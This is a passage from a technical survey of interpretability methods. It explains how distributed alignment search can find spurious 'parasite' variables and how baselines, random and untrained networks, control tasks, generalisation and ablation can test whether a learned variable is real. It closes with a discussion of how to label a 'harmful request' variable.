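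The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the computation. The copying network can also be described with coordinates a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Its output is then √2a − √2b + h₃, which equals x − x + x. In this description, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel, and swapping a changes one of them. Wu and colleagues consider this description legitimate. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in such a small network, but think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a language model contains a pair of signals that happen to cancel.

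The result with random MLP weights supports Makelov and colleagues, because training can't have put a cancelling pair in those weights. But Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because it overlaps with a null space.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general kind of false variable than the ones in the dispute about null spaces. It combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, with activations above a positive threshold in one group and below the matching negative threshold in the other. A steering direction controls the output. The network behaves as the high-level model predicts for a true variable when activations along this direction are above a positive threshold, and as it predicts for a false one when they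 are below the matching negative threshold.

If the network uses these two directions independently, a variable that combines them is a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues admit that "independently" is hard to define for a neural network. They suggest that either of two signs is sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect how the steering direction controls the output.

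Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". Someone adds a neuron whose value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every text. It doesn't follow the rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which would produce "The woman next to the counter are". But a linear map can join the new neuron to the direction that controls the verb, and swaps will then make it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb's number.

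### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the layer has only two coordinates. The first, g, is the added neuron. The second, n, is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when n is positive. The activations are then (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman".

An alignment map can use the new coordinates

u₁ = g, u₂ = n − g

This map is linear and invertible, since g = u₁ and n = u₁ + u₂. It turns "man" into (−1, 0) and "woman" into (1, −2). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, copying u₁ gives (1, 0). Mapping this back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the model outputs "are", as the false rule predicts. With the base and source reversed, copying u₁ gives g = −1 and n = −3, and the model outputs "is", which also matches the rule.

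The map works because changing u₁ while holding u₂ fixed changes n and g by the same amount. A swap therefore adds a difference in gender to the coordinate for number, even though nothing in the original model connects the two.

A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction. When both inputs have the same n, the direction halfway between the two axes changes n the most, adding half of the difference in g. For "man" and "woman" the difference is 2, so n rises from −1 to 0 and the two verb forms are tied. If the gender neuron took the values −1.5 and +1.5 instead, n would reach 0.5 and the rotation would also produce "are".

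Copying u₁ between two inputs with feminine subjects shows that the rule is false. The rule requires "are", but the copy changes nothing and the model still writes "is". This doesn't count against the map in the agreement experiment by Sutter and colleagues, because they trained the swap to leave the odds between the two verb forms unchanged for pairs with the same gender. Their experiment therefore shows that a swap can make gender control the change in the verb, but not that the model follows the complete rule.

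### When a linear map can find a parasite

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make a network match the combined variable perfectly if a steering direction and a discriminative direction exist and aren't parallel, and the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. For pairs within one group, their proof shows only that the swap preserves the network's output, so the swap gives the right label only if the network already agrees with the high-level model on the base input.

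The third condition ensures that the same map can change the output for pairs from different groups without changing it for pairs from the same group. Suppose g now varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, while n stays at −1. Suppose also that the verb is reliably plural only when n is above 0.2 and reliably singular only when n is below −0.2.

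A swap between genders must raise n by more than 1.2, and the difference in g may be as small as 1.8, so the map must multiply this difference by more than 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A swap within one gender must raise n by less than 0.8, and the difference in g may be as large as 0.2, so the multiplier must be below 0.8/0.2 = 4. Any value between 0.67 and 4 works, including the earlier map's multiplier of 1. If the gender readings were so noisy that the upper limit fell below the lower one, no multiplier would work.

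Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem, with stricter conditions, for rotations, which can't amplify a difference. In this example, the gender readings would have to be below −1.2 or above +1.2. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes parasites harder to find but does not rule them out.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

Real models usually have some direction that separates inputs by gender, so no neuron needs to be added. Sutter and colleagues tested the false rule on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model that handles both gender and number agreement well. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs, swapping activations at the last token of the subject.

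They compared an ordinary rotation, with one coordinate for the variable, with a slightly more flexible map. The second map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The swap still copies only the first coordinate. This rotation-plus-linear map has just enough freedom to read along one direction in a plane and write along another.

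The rotation-plus-linear map made the subject's gender control the verb across many layers of Pythia-1B, most strongly in layer 4. The rotation alone had some effect but couldn't do this consistently. The difference was similar in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best rotation increased the odds of the verb form required by the false rule about 8-fold, and the best rotation-plus-linear map increased them about 17-fold.

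In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the more flexible map, with both multiplying the odds by about 12 in their best layers. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasites there, but these swaps also made gender control a verb that does not normally depend on it. The problem may therefore affect ordinary DAS as well as methods that use more flexible maps.

Sutter and colleagues found the same kind of effect for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a map on sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" to make the model's judgement depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. On new sentences, swapping the two topics made the intended judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

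### The carry in two-digit addition

A spurious result is more dangerous when the high-level variable is plausible. Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether a verb is plural, but the carry is a plausible variable in two-digit addition, and rotations had failed to locate it in the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues.

Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry. Copying the carry from the source should change the base's answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of these problems. They trained both maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The rotation again failed to make the swaps work consistently, but the rotation-plus-linear map succeeded, with its best result in layer 20.

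This could have meant that the carry was there and the rotation was too restrictive to isolate it. To check, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to produce arithmetically wrong changes. Removing or adding a carry had to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If the number is 3, for example, the swap above should change 91 to 88.

The map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for each of these numbers. Addition involves no variable that turns a missing carry into a difference of 3, so the map must have joined two directions, one that separates problems with a carry from those without and one that shifts the answer. Since it can do this for any of the nine wrong numbers, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses a carry.

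### Mapping what each position does

Sutter and colleagues also examined the plane formed by the map's first two coordinates. They moved the activation of a randomly chosen test prompt to each point on a grid in this plane and recorded how the output changed. The resulting landscape shows which positions lead to which outputs. They then marked where the activations of ordinary prompts lie.

Ordinary prompts with a carry and those without formed two groups on opposite sides of one diagonal. Both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 were on either side of the other diagonal. The landscape for gender and verb number had the same structure.

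If a variable is genuine, moving a prompt's representation to where the other group normally lies should change the output. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, where singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the two-dimensional example, however, moving "man" to (1, −1), the usual position of "woman", leaves the verb as "is". The swap produces "are" only because it copies one coordinate and not the other.

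The angle between the two directions is less informative, because the linear part of the map can change angles. But parallel directions stay parallel under any invertible linear map, so the chosen coordinates alone don't explain the contrast with number agreement, where one direction both separates the inputs and controls the verb. A landscape also can't show whether the two directions are unrelated or belong to signals that normally cancel out, which is the same ambiguity as in the copying network.

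Another test is to remove the plane altogether. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the part of the layer 20 activation that lies in the plane, Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes instead gave 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. Llama can therefore add almost as well without this plane, although a swap within it can control the answer.

Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the plane. The drop of 0.3 points was also slightly larger than the variation between random planes, so the plane may play a minor role. These results also don't rule out a non-linear carry variable. Sutter and colleagues couldn't run the deletion test on the false agreement rule because Pythia doesn't follow that rule.

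The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are the special case of parasite features in which the discriminative direction has no effect at all and the steering direction is normally inactive. A parasite feature doesn't have to meet either condition. For example, the model can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction for number is active whenever the model chooses a verb. Checking for overlap with a null space could therefore miss such features.

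### Activations outside their normal range

An interchange intervention copies a value that the network produces, but it may combine that value with others that never occur alongside it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls the results divergent representations. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates keeps every such combination inside.

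They also measured how far interventions moved activations from their normal distribution in practice. They tested Boundless DAS on the price task, SAE reconstructions, and adding the average difference between two groups of activations. All three moved activations further from the normal distribution than ordinary samples were from each other.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what the rest of the network computes. One example is a change in the null space of the next weight matrix. Another is a change to a coordinate for which only the sign matters. If the coordinate is 1 in one context and 3 in another, copying the 1 into the second context may create a new combination of values, but the output will be the same. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim being made. A null-space change doesn't affect a layer's total output, but it can change the contributions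 of individual weights to that total.

The harmful cases activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example in which a network assigns an input to class A if the total output of three units is positive. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. On the two ordinary examples of class A, the units output (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and on class B they all output zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B examples gives (0, 0, 0.5).

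The network now answers A, as intended, but through the third unit, which is never active on the ordinary examples. Someone who looked only at the answer would conclude that the intervention had recreated the network's usual way of recognising class A.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the example, the third unit also contributes to a class C, as does a signal from the context. The intervention still gives the answer A when this signal is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above. On ordinary inputs, the signal must be at least 1 to produce C. An intervention can therefore pass every test in one set of contexts and fail in another. The researchers recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing interventions in varied contexts.

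### Keeping swaps close to ordinary activations

As a partial remedy, the researchers add a second loss to DAS. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs on which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap is supposed to produce. They average the network's activations on these inputs to get a target, h_t, and penalise the swapped activation h* for differing from it:

Loss = DAS loss + ε × ( ½ ‖h* − h_t‖² − ½ cos(h*, h_t) )

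The first term in brackets measures the distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The weight ε controls how much these terms count relative to producing the right answer. On the price task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tried a version that uses only the coordinates assigned to high-level variables and drops the DAS loss. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, ten classes and 16 dimensions of noise. Average divergence fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and IIA rose slightly, from 0.997 to 0.999. The learned map also worked better on classes spaced differently from those in training. Across runs, lower divergence in training correlated with higher IIA on these unfamiliar classes.

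The choice of target matters for parasites. In the two-dimensional example, the swap from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), which is also the activation for "women", so comparing it with all ordinary activations would reveal nothing unusual. But the false rule's only variable is the subject's gender, so the target would be the average over the feminine subjects in the data. If these are all singular, as in the experiment on Pythia, the target is (1, −1), where the model writes "is". No swap can stay close to this target and also produce "are", so the two parts of the loss would conflict.

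The researchers did not test their method on parasite features. The method needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values, which were scarce in the original data for the price task. It also penalises harmless as well as harmful divergence, and the researchers have tried the version for individual variables only on artificial data. Even a small remaining divergence could activate a hidden pathway, so the method lowers this risk but does not remove it.

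## Testing whether a learned variable is really used

A learned variable can reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) because of unbalanced labels, accidental structure, a memorised lookup table, or two directions that the network never connects. Researchers sometimes treat a high IIA as sufficient evidence anyway. Trinley and colleagues, for example, write that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented", although their comparison across datasets went further than this. No single test rules out every false explanation. Starting with tests that need no training saves work, because a claim that fails one of them doesn't need the others.

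### Baselines and random maps

Three strategies can score well without using any variable: leaving the base input's answer unchanged, always giving the source input's answer, and always giving the most common answer. Anyone judging whether a learned variable is really used should first compute each strategy's accuracy from the inputs and labels, and take the highest as the baseline.

Suppose 70% of swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and a learned variable has an IIA of 0.85. The variable may be right on all of those swaps but on only half of the swaps that should change the answer, since 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85. Computing IIA separately for the two kinds of swap would show this. A variable fails the test if its IIA is close to the baseline, or if nearly all of its correct results come from swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Passing shows that the swap transfers relevant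 information, but a swap that copies much more than the variable could also pass.

The next test keeps the layer, the token and the number of coordinates, but replaces the learned directions with random ones. If IIA barely drops, the learned directions are not responsible for the result. On Alpaca, IIA dropped a lot. The comparison can be unfair because researchers often report the best learned map from many layers, tokens and starting points but try only one random map. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives its random controls the same tuning as the real interventions and keeps the best result from three random draws. The real interventions still raised the target output to a median rank in the top 70 in every domain, compared with a median rank of about 200 to 550 for the random ones.

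Even a well-matched random map is not trained by gradient descent, so a learned map might do better only because training found accidental structure to exploit. To check for this, researchers also have to run the same search on a network that has learned nothing.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the standard analysis they used had not corrected for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with a BERT network with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

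Testing 600 combinations of layer and component at that threshold should produce about 30 false findings, most of which a standard correction removes. DAS has a similar problem when researchers try many locations and report the best one. They can avoid it by choosing the location on one set of pairs and calculating the final IIA on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as harder the case where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with the same analysis of a random network. Both comparisons matter because a rotation can pick up accidental structure, as it did in the random LLaMA network.

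Besides randomising all the weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the network. If a variable scores just as well before the network can do the task, the variable probably doesn't explain how the network does it.

A learned variable that scores high on a trained network and low on a random one could still be a parasite feature. A search can combine the many well-organised directions in a trained network, such as those for gender and verb number. A random network may have nothing comparable to combine, so its low score doesn't show that the trained network really uses the variable.

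### Control tasks

A control task gives the search an arbitrary target, and selectivity is the gap between its scores on the real and arbitrary tasks. Hewitt and Liang tested classifiers on ELMo, an older language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear classifier was almost as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but scored 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

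Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network encodes something. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted this idea to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 tasks about English grammar, including verb agreement. The base text might be "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". They measured how much a swap along one direction changed the odds of the two words:

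Effect = log [ ( p(is) / p(are) ) × ( p\*(are) / p\*(is) ) ]

Here p is a probability before the swap and p\* is a probability after it. The control task kept the same two groups of texts but replaced "is" with "dog" and "are" with "give". DAS then had to find a direction that made the model choose between these irrelevant words.

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.10 before the swap, and 0.05 and 0.50 afterwards. The odds of "are" over "is" rise by a factor of 6 × 10 = 60, so the effect is log 60, or about 4.1. In the control task, suppose the odds of "give" over "dog" change by a factor of 20, an effect of about 3.0. The selectivity is the difference, 1.1. Most of the original effect could therefore be due to how easily DAS can control the output.

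The table shows average results for four Pythia models, with each effect followed by its selectivity. The researchers took the best token position in every layer, then averaged over layers and tasks. "Difference in means" is the direction from the average activation of one group to that of the other.

| Pythia model | DAS | Linear classifier | Difference in means | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
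| 14 million parameters | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 | 1.04 / 1.24 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
| 160 million | 7.93 / 2.93 | 3.13 / 3.27 | 2.23 / 2.34 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

DAS always had by far the largest effect. In the largest model, however, the correction removed about three-quarters of that effect, and the classifier was more selective. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from training it with access to the model's outputs. They also found that DAS had an effect in the one-billion-parameter model before the model was trained and at every stage of its training.

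The comparison with classifiers needs some caution because DAS trains a new direction for the control words and a classifier does not. A classifier learns only to separate the two groups of texts, so renaming the groups "dog" and "give" leaves its direction unchanged. Its control score is just the accidental effect of that direction on two irrelevant words. This score was sometimes slightly negative, which is why some selectivities in the table are higher than the corresponding effects on the original task.

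A poor result on this control also doesn't prove that the original variable is false. DAS still had to find whether the subject was singular or plural, and only the output words were arbitrary. The control shows that the search can connect a real distinction to an unrelated output, as it did when Sutter and colleagues made the carry change a sum by 3 instead of 10. The IIA is then little evidence of which output the network connects to that distinction. Another control could divide the subjects into two random groups and keep "is" and "are", to test whether the search can also create the distinction.

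### Later uses and limits of control tasks

Researchers still use control tasks for classifiers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns every word a random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by recognising an activation's position. The paper adapts the control to check for this.

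One of its controls gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a classifier can learn the labels only from the position. The other control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position no longer helps to distinguish successes from failures. All 50 classifiers in the main results had positive selectivity, meaning that they predicted the real labels better than the shuffled ones. Selectivity averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, measured as a difference in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure.

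The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but two earlier papers suggest that this is too strong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but always has the same random tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise words, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method even though other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score isn't necessarily due to the classifier, because the activations may already contain what is needed to learn random tags, such as the identity of each word.

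### New inputs and formats

A lookup table can give the right results for the inputs used to build it, but there is no reason to expect it to work on others. The test set should therefore contain new inputs and new kinds of input. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their benchmark. In the task about Mary and John, it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so researchers can't adjust a method to those names and objects.

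A low score on new inputs needs to be compared with the score on familiar ones. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the search for a carry mostly failed on new problems. But it had also scored only 3.1% and 9.4%, in the two versions of the model, on the problems used to choose between training runs. The search had therefore never found a working variable, so its failure on new problems doesn't show that one failed to transfer.

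Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a learned variable could predict when a model would make mistakes in an unfamiliar format. For example, they replaced the dollar sign in the price task with the Turkish lira sign. They copied the activations that encoded a variable such as "the price is above the lower bound" from the new problem into ordinary problems that the model had solved. If the copied activations often had the wrong effect, the model had probably not computed the variable properly for the new problem, so they predicted that its answer would be wrong.

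With the new currency format, this method predicted the correctness of Llama 3's answers with an AUC of 0.856, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. A classifier trained on activations at the last token scored 0.955 on ordinary problems but 0.627 with the new format. The variable-based method performed best in eight of ten altered settings across five tasks.

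This is better evidence than an IIA on more pairs of the same kind, because the prediction is about what the model does without any intervention. But Huang and colleagues also found encodings in early layers that had a high IIA and predicted mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Failing to predict mistakes is therefore not enough reason to reject a variable.

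### Generalisation as a criterion

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard explain why generalisation should matter. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any translation, however complicated, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Such a translation lets us control the network's behaviour exactly as the algorithm predicts. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than this when explaining one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network.

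People usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the network will do on other inputs or after further training. Many tasks also have no clear boundary. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that, for these purposes, an implementation explains behaviour well only if it generalises.

Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with two shapes and two faces. The child might judge whether the shapes match, judge whether the faces match, and then compare the two judgements. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also manage the task with arrows in place of faces. A child who fails may have a variable for "same expression" but not for "same" in general.

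To pass an equivalent test, a network must give the variable the right value when it processes arrows. A contrived map provides no reason to expect this, because the network's processing never had to conform to the map. If the network itself uses the encoding, new inputs should reach it in the usual way. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as a partial reason to prefer linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to differ between tasks and kinds of system. They also warn that more powerful searches are more likely to find a variable that exists only on the inputs used to locate it.

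They therefore use generalisation to judge whether an explanation is useful, not whether a network implements an algorithm in the minimal sense. Even for that purpose, it rules out some false variables but not others. The table shows how it applies to cases from earlier sections.

| Claimed variable | Swaps on new inputs | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First-named giver, in untrained Pythia | Fail on new names | The failed transfer itself |
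| Price comparison, in random LLaMA | Fail on changed prompts | The failed transfer itself |
| Gender as the cause of verb number, in Pythia | Work on new sentences | The model's ordinary sentences don't follow the rule |
| Carry, in Llama 3.1 | Work on new sums | The search can produce wrong changes just as well |
| Word entailment, in BERT | Should work on any new words | Moving one of the two stored words changes the answer |

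Memorised and accidental maps fail to transfer because they depend on details of the training inputs. Parasite features can transfer because each of their two directions is real. For example, if one direction reliably represents gender in new sentences and another reliably controls the model's verbs, a swap that joins them will also work on those sentences. Transfer fails only if one of the directions stops working in the new setting.

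Predicting ordinary behaviour exposes the false gender rule, but not the false carry, because adding with a carry gives the right answers. Mistakes might help distinguish a false carry from a real one. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a common requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong. If Llama made a mistake such as answering 81 to 27 + 64, a carry it really used would often have the wrong value, while a false carry's value might be unrelated to the mistake. Llama rarely gets a two-digit sum wrong, so this test would need many problems or harder ones.

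A variable that the network really uses can also fail to transfer to new prompts. The network may encode it one way for English prompts and another way for French ones, or store it at a different token when the format changes. When transfer fails, the researcher should check that the network still does the task on the new prompts, repeat the search there, and limit the original claim to the kinds of prompts where it held.

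### Removing the subspace

Removing a subspace shows whether the network needs it on ordinary inputs. If removing it lowers accuracy barely more than removing random subspaces of the same size, as happened with the supposed carry subspace in Llama, there is reason to doubt that the network uses the variable.

A network may use a variable even if deleting it from one place has no effect, because several pathways may each be sufficient for the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Suppose a network stores "the price is above the lower bound" in two places and needs only one of them. Deleting either copy alone would have no effect, so the researcher would have to delete both to see that the network uses the variable. Checking every location where the search succeeded, separately and together, makes the researcher less likely to conclude wrongly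 that the variable is unused.

A large drop in accuracy isn't conclusive either, since the subspace may also contain other information, or deleting it may push activations outside their normal range. The kinds of mistakes the model makes are more informative. Removing the comparison with the lower bound should affect answers about cheap items, but the model should still be able to reject items above the upper bound. If the removal makes the model worse at everything, including unrelated questions, the researcher has probably removed more than the variable.

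### Many explanations for one small network

A variable that passes all of these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

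The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that gave all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Often more than one gate fit. For example, a neuron whose value is the sum of the two inputs can be 0, 1 or 2. If values above 0.5 count as true, it computes "or", but if only values above 1.5 count as true, it computes "and". The researchers kept only the interpretations consistent with the neurons before and after, and still found an average of about 536 for each circuit.

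They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables, as DAS does. They tested two algorithms by trying every group of neurons and every way of assigning activations to true and false. Both algorithms had mappings with an IIA of 100%. There were 159 in total, not counting restricted versions of other mappings. Together, the two approaches produced 45,702 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

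The search used whole neurons, without a rotation or a RevNet, so restricting the alignment map does not guarantee a single explanation. The task also gives little basis for choosing between explanations, because it has only four combinations of inputs apart from small amounts of noise.

More neurons made the problem worse. As each of the two hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

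Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that a network has fewer alternative explanations when it must use the same neurons for more tasks. It is unclear whether this helps with language models, which do far more tasks but also have far more neurons. Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

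They conclude that the field's current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that needing one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to satisfy several independent criteria. They also consider that uniqueness may not be necessary.

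### When rival explanations can both be right

Several descriptions of the same system can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's minimal account of implementation, one network can implement many algorithms without contradiction. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that works well for that purpose.

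Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible may be compatible. They count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but both locations are right if the network computes a value in one layer and passes it to the next. For example, Alpaca's comparison of the price with the bounds appeared just after the price and again at the end of the prompt, and these findings fit together as two stages of one process. Explanations can also be compatible when one is more detailed than the other. A model of Alpaca with only the lower-bound comparison leaves out the upper-bound comparison but doesn't rule it out.

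Other rivals do conflict. If two algorithms predict different answers for the same change to the same activations, at most one prediction can be right, and a researcher can test them by making the change. But when each algorithm has its own map, the two may never make predictions about the same change, and both can have a perfect IIA. The pluralist reply is then harder to assess, because the explanations agree on every test so far but may disagree about new inputs.

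*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. If the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation, restricting them or preferring smaller ones can help. If the network has several sufficient pathways, the researcher needs more targeted interventions. In either case, researchers who make a claim about a variable should name the rival explanations they tested and the interventions that could have told them apart.

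### An invented example of a full report

The network, variable and results in this example are invented. A language model reads today's date, a deadline, and whether an applicant has an extension. It answers "reject" if the application is late and the applicant has no extension, and "accept" otherwise. A researcher claims that eight of the 4,096 coordinates in one layer encode the true-or-false variable "the application is late".

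The researcher trained rotations at ten layers and two token positions, with three starting points for each combination, or 60 runs in total. They chose the run that did best on one set of pairs and tested it on 1,000 new pairs, half of which should change the answer.

| What the researcher measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on all new pairs | 0.91 | 0.75 for always giving the source's answer |
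| IIA where the answer should change | 0.87 | 0 for a swap that does nothing |
| IIA where the answer should stay the same | 0.95 | 1.00 for a swap that does nothing |
| IIA for the best of 60 random maps | 0.56 | 0.91 for the learned map |
| IIA for the same search on an untrained network | 0.65 | 0.63 for always answering "accept" |
| IIA for the same search with "dog" and "give" as answers | 0.84 | 0.91 with the real answers |
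| IIA with dates written as numbers | 0.89 | The model solves 93% of these problems |
| IIA with prompts in French | 0.58 | The model solves 92% of these problems |
| Accuracy after removing the subspace | 71% | 94% before; 93–94% after removing random subspaces |
| IIA for a rival variable, the whole deadline | 0.66 | 0.64 for the best trivial strategy with this rival's labels |
| After the original swap, the model gives the source's number when asked how many days late the application is | 74% | 5% without the swap |

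The IIA of 0.91 is well above the scores for trivial strategies, random maps and the untrained network. But the search did almost as well with "dog" and "give", so it could have linked lateness to an output that the network does not normally connect with lateness. The drop in accuracy after removing the subspace is better evidence that the network uses it. A reader could not tell from the IIA alone whether the subspace was a parasite feature.

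The claim should cover only English prompts, because the model can do the task in French but this subspace doesn't work there. The last row also shows that the subspace usually stores the number of days, from which a later layer could compute whether the application is late. The results therefore support the claim that, in English, the network uses a subspace that encodes how late an application is, but they don't show that the network has already reduced this to a true-or-false value.

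## Learning variables for loosely defined values

When a variable is clearly defined, such as whether an application is late or whether a sum needs a carry, researchers who disagree about a counterfactual label can work out who is right. They often can't do this for value concepts such as harm, honesty and fairness, because people dispute which cases these concepts cover and there is no agreed causal model of how they should affect an output. DAS still needs labels, so somebody has to decide what the network should do after each swap.

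### Counterfactual labels for a harmful request

Suppose a researcher proposes a high-level model with one variable, "the request is harmful", and the rule that the network refuses if the variable is true and answers otherwise. If the base input asks how to bake bread and the source input asks how to poison a neighbour, nearly everyone would label only the second request harmful. If we swap the source's value of the variable into the base run, the network should refuse to explain how to bake bread.

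For other requests, the label depends on the definition of "harmful". One reasonable definition is that a request is harmful if a correct answer would make it easier to injure or rob someone. Another is that it is harmful if the person asking seems to intend to injure or rob someone.

| Base input | Source input | Label if harm depends on what the answer makes easier | Label if harm depends on apparent intent |
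|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed? | Refuse | Answer |
| What is seven times eight? | I'm going to hurt my brother tonight. What is the capital of Chile? | Answer | Refuse |
| How can I break into my neighbour's house? | For my crime novel, how would a burglar open a locked window? | Refuse | Answer |

In the last row, the base is harmful under both definitions, so the network should refuse before the swap. Copying the variable from the novelist's request changes that only under the second definition.

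A network might encode dangerous content in one subspace and hostile intent in another, and a search could then succeed with either set of labels. The network would use both variables, and the results would not show which one should be called "harm". The two could also be hard to tell apart on a typical test set. If only 5 of 100 pairs are like the ones in the table, a subspace that follows one definition perfectly scores 95% on labels from the other.

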